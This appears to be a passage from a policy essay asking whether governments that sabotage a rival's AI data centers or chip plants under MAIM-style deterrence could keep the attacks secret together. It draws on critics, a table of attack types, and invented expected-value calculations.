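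Abecassis points out that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to force rivals to accept inspections, but a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He also thinks sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether a threatened government would stop its program, since it would lose about as much by stopping as it would in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival keeps racing, because the rival has to spend money protecting its project and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

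A potential attacker might also be too afraid of retaliation to act. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, rate the risk of war as "high" both in a world of mutual sabotage threats and in an American race for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, but expects this kind of deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving.

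Two of the RAND critics have since suggested alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough that attacks on it achieve less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint and assurances over threats of preventive war.

### What rivals must see and the public need not

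For MAIM to work, governments have to see much of each other's AI development. Barnett and Scher note that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival government to spy on the project and damage it.

After an attack, the victim has to recognize it as one. If engineers blame a faulty network switch, they will replace the switch and carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. This seems right for the decision to start a project, since a company that expects to lose every large training run has less reason to begin one. But they also say that early escalations "act as a message that a line has been crossed". The victim can't do much with that message unless it knows who sent it and what would satisfy them.

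An attacker could solve this by telling the victim privately, as Saudi Arabia apparently did with Iran in 2026. Until then, the attacker is keeping a secret from its victim. Once both governments know about the attack, they can collude to hide it from others.

Deterrence doesn't require the public to know any of this, and a leader may find it easier to back down if the public doesn't know. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat could look weak or seem to be giving in to blackmail. A president who quietly slowed a project would avoid that accusation as long as the secret was kept.

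Secrecy is convenient for MAIM but not essential to it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to change so that governments can openly justify sabotaging a rival's bid for superintelligence, which would give them less reason to conceal an attack.

MAIM's supporters also recommend measures that would affect how easily an attack could be kept secret. They want data centers in remote places so that a strike would endanger fewer civilians. Remote sites would also have fewer neighbors to film an attack. But supporters also want governments to explain in advance what would provoke sabotage. If those warnings became public, people would suspect an attack whenever a project near the stated limit had a serious failure, even an accidental one. If the two governments let international inspectors into data centers, the inspectors would be witnesses too, as the IAEA's were at Natanz.

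### Four kinds of attack

The table gives rough judgments, based on the earlier cases, about an attack on a large AI data center or chip plant in peacetime. It leaves out acknowledgement, which only governments control.

| Attack | How far outsiders would probably get | Who could reveal it | Could both governments call it an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert degradation of software or models | They might notice a delay, but would need a leak to learn more | Staff; investors asking about a late product | Yes, easily |
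| Insider sabotage | They would notice and locate serious physical damage, but attribution would need a leak or a trial | Staff, police, the insider | Usually |
| Disruption of power or supplies | They would notice it and probably locate it, with partial evidence of damage and doubtful attribution | Customers, neighbors, utilities, suppliers, investors | Yes, if it happened once |
| Missile or drone strike | They would locate it and show damage within days, with attribution likely | Neighbors, satellites, customers, other governments | For a day or two after a small drone attack; not after a missile strike |

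**Software and models.** Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training. They would probably notice interference, go back to a saved copy and lose some time. To outsiders, this would look like a model that came out late or disappointed its users, which often happens without sabotage.

A few dozen engineers might know that something strange had happened, but fewer people would know that a foreign government was responsible. Even the victim's intelligence services could misidentify the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney point out that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits. Disclosure rules wouldn't force the company to name the attacker, so secrecy would mostly depend on a few people not talking.

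The governments can't fully control an employee or contractor who commits sabotage. Colleagues would notice if security officers took the saboteur away. A trial would put evidence on the public record, though a government could avoid this by not prosecuting. The saboteur might also talk to a journalist years later.

However, the governments could blame an employee with a grudge instead of claiming that the damage was accidental. They would admit that it was sabotage but hide the state behind it, and reporters would find the story hard to disprove. It would also be more believable than an accident when the damage is obviously deliberate.

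An attack on power or supplies would involve more companies, each with some of the evidence. A utility would know how its line failed, and a supplier would know what left its factory. An insurer would also have a financial reason to find the cause, because many policies exclude acts of war. Any of these companies might accept that the failure was an accident, as people accepted TSMC's account of the contaminated chemical in 2019. They would be harder to persuade if the same company had a second failure, or if they shared their evidence with each other.

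Cloud customers would notice a long power cut, as Amazon's did, but backup generators could hide a short interruption completely.

The most important chip plants are in Taiwan, so Washington and Beijing would also need Taipei's cooperation to keep an attack on them secret. Taiwan's government would have a strong interest in telling its allies that China had attacked its main industry.

**Missiles and drones.** If a small drone started a fire at a data center, the owner could claim for a day or two that an electrical fault had caused it. That claim would not work after a missile strike, because residents would hear the strike and film the smoke, and other governments might have tracked the launch.

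The two governments could still hide how much damage the attack did. After the 2024 strike near Isfahan, Iran denied any damage and Israel did not contradict it. The owner of a data center could similarly admit to a small fire and say its computers were unaffected. Analysts with a picture of the hole in the roof would struggle to prove otherwise, because they couldn't see how many chips had burned.

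Joint concealment would only work for a light strike, and only if the victim tolerated a physical attack on its territory. Barnett and Scher call destroying data centers a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations. They add that most historical sabotage of this kind took place in wartime.

### When silence pays

A simple calculation shows how likely exposure has to be before a government would do better to speak. All the numbers here are invented.

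Suppose a government gains B from a secret that holds, mainly through a lower risk of war. If the public finds out, the government pays a cost C for having hidden the attack. The chance of exposure is p. Even after exposure, a share k of the original benefit survives if both governments refuse to acknowledge the act and it becomes an open secret. If speaking out immediately is worth zero, the expected value of silence is:

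(1 − p)B + p(kB − C)

Silence pays when this is greater than zero, which means that:

p < B / (B(1 − k) + C)

If B and C are both 10 and none of the benefit survives exposure (k = 0), the limit is 10/20, or 0.50, so the government should keep quiet only if exposure is less likely than not. If half the benefit survives (k = 0.5), the limit rises to 10/15, or about 0.67, so silence is worth trying even when exposure is somewhat more likely than not.

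Carson claims that press coverage weakens control over escalation but doesn't remove it, which would mean that k is above zero. A delay before exposure has a similar effect, because some of the danger may have passed by then. In 2007, Israel seems to have gained most of what it wanted from silence in the weeks before anyone found the reactor.

Both governments will keep the secret only if the chance of exposure is below each one's limit, and those limits may differ. Suppose the attacker has the figures above, with a limit of 0.67, but the victim's leader would lose three times as much if voters discovered a cover-up. With C at 30, the victim's limit is 10/35, or about 0.29. If the chance of exposure is 0.4, the attacker would keep the secret but the victim would not.

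Each government also has to consider whether the other will reveal the attack. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that outsiders reveal it and an independent 0.3 probability that the rival government does. The probability that at least one reveals it is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.58. This is between the limits of 0.50 and 0.67, so the decision depends on whether an open secret would still be useful.

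In Goddard's roundtable, Jessica Weeks gives two reasons to expect C to be high in a democracy. A leader who conceals military action abroad may look passive in the face of a threat, and if the news leaks, voters may feel she evaded the usual checks on her power. A president who hid a Chinese attack would probably face both complaints. Weeks thinks autocrats have less to fear from either, which suggests Beijing would find it easier than Washington to stay silent.

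Carson replies that a president can reduce the first problem by telling hawkish legislators about covert retaliation in a closed briefing. But the briefing would increase the number of people who could leak the secret.

### Why both might stay quiet

Joint concealment is most plausible when the two countries are hostile but not at war, and the attack targets software at a data center that trains models for one company. The attack would leave nothing to photograph. Only the company's staff and a few officials would need to keep quiet, and the company would want to, because news that a foreign government had broken in would worry its investors and customers.

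The government could encourage an attacked company to stay silent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that because private companies own the key AI assets, a deterrence policy has to settle how government and industry coordinate. Officials could use the same arrangements to agree with a company on what it would say after an attack. A government that is also a large customer has more influence over the company, as it does with satellite companies.

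Past threats of retaliation are another reason to keep an attack quiet. If the American public learned that China had wrecked a major AI project, the president would have to decide whether it was the kind of cyberattack the US government had said might justify a nuclear response. Doing nothing would make him look weak, but responding too forcefully could start a war. China's leaders would face a similar choice after an American attack. If only the two governments know about an attack, neither has to make that choice in public.

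Abecassis offers some suggestive evidence from tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments in an imagined crisis. He has often seen the American and Chinese teams covertly sabotage each other's AI projects, with both projects continuing more slowly. He hasn't yet seen an exercise in which sabotage or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players in an exercise don't have to worry about a real press or a real election. But two governments could conceivably treat covert sabotage as a normal part of competing, much as they treat espionage now.

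### Why one of them might talk

John Schuessler's criticism of Carson in Goddard's roundtable is a particular problem for anyone who expects rivals to jointly conceal an attack on AI infrastructure. Schuessler thinks major powers keep wars secret when they care about the outcome but could accept losing. He asks whether the stakes can become so high that losing would be worse than anything else, even a much larger war. In his view, Carson's theory would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

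MAIM assumes that the stakes in AI are at least that high. If leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others, a victim of sabotage may not be very interested in keeping the conflict small. Leaders who don't believe this have much less reason to sabotage anyone.

Carson replies to Schuessler that leaders fear unintended escalation, in which each side responds to the other's last step until neither is in control. Even a government willing to take large risks might want to avoid that. But this argument doesn't apply if one side has decided it would rather fight than fall behind.

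I think the stakes of one attack can be much lower than the stakes of the whole race. If sabotage sets a company's training back three weeks, its government can tolerate the delay and may prefer to say nothing. It would react very differently if it believed its rival was three weeks from a decisive lead. Joint silence is therefore more likely for small attacks early in a race than for a large one near the end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. An attack on a chip plant during such a crisis would be one of the hardest to keep quiet.

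A victim may also want publicity. A president who revealed Chinese sabotage could ask Congress for money to protect data centers and press allies to restrict sales of chips. He could also use the attack to justify a faster national AI program. In the calculation above, speaking was worth zero. If it is worth R instead, silence pays only when:

p < (B − R) / (B(1 − k) + C)

With R at 4, B and C at 10 and k at 0.5, the limit falls from 0.67 to 6/15, or 0.40. If speaking is worth as much as a successful secret, silence is never the better choice. Ukraine was in roughly this position from 2014.

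The attacker might want people to know too. A secret attack warns only the government that knows about it, so an attacker who wanted to deter other countries and companies working on similar projects would have to take credit, or at least let the story leak. Iran publicized its attacks on Amazon partly to frighten other companies.

Even if both governments prefer silence, their officials may talk. In his 2019 interview with E-International Relations, Carson said that Donald Trump's disclosures early in his first term, and leaks by discontented officials, must have reduced confidence in America's ability to keep secrets. The leaks about the Saudi and Emirati strikes in 2026 support his view.

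Leaks would be a serious risk with AI because so many of the people involved work for private companies. An engineer who thinks a company is hiding foreign sabotage may see good reasons to tell the public. Some of these companies' employees already speak openly about the dangers of their work. Governments can punish officials who reveal secrets, but they have less control over an employee who has worked out what happened without seeing a classified document.

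### Silence makes attacks cheaper

If both governments managed to keep attacks secret, more attacks might follow. Carson told E-International Relations that this drawback of collusion was "something of a moral hazard." *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes the related point that aggressors are deterred only if they think they might be caught.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker gains 6 by delaying a rival's AI project. If the victim makes the attack public, it will have to retaliate openly, and the attacker will lose 10. If the victim keeps quiet, it will retaliate covertly, and the attacker will lose only 3. Attacking therefore leaves the attacker 4 worse off if the victim goes public and 3 better off if it doesn't, so the attack is worthwhile when the chance of silence is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

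The victim could try to fix this by making covert retaliation more painful. Carson notes that exposure is not the only way to punish an attacker, and he and Keren Yarhi-Milo have studied whether covert retaliation can also show resolve. But a government that retaliates in secret has to be sure that its rival understands why, and that the rival was responsible for the original damage. Training runs fail and transformers catch fire for ordinary reasons, and a government that was already expecting sabotage could easily retaliate for an accident. Outside experts couldn't point out the mistake, because the whole exchange would be hidden.

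Secret sabotage may also become harder to sustain. Barnett and Scher ask whether it would remain possible after several rounds, since each attack uses up a method and gives the victim a reason to improve its defenses. An attacker who could no longer interfere with a rival's software would have to give up or attack power lines and buildings, which outsiders would be far more likely to notice.
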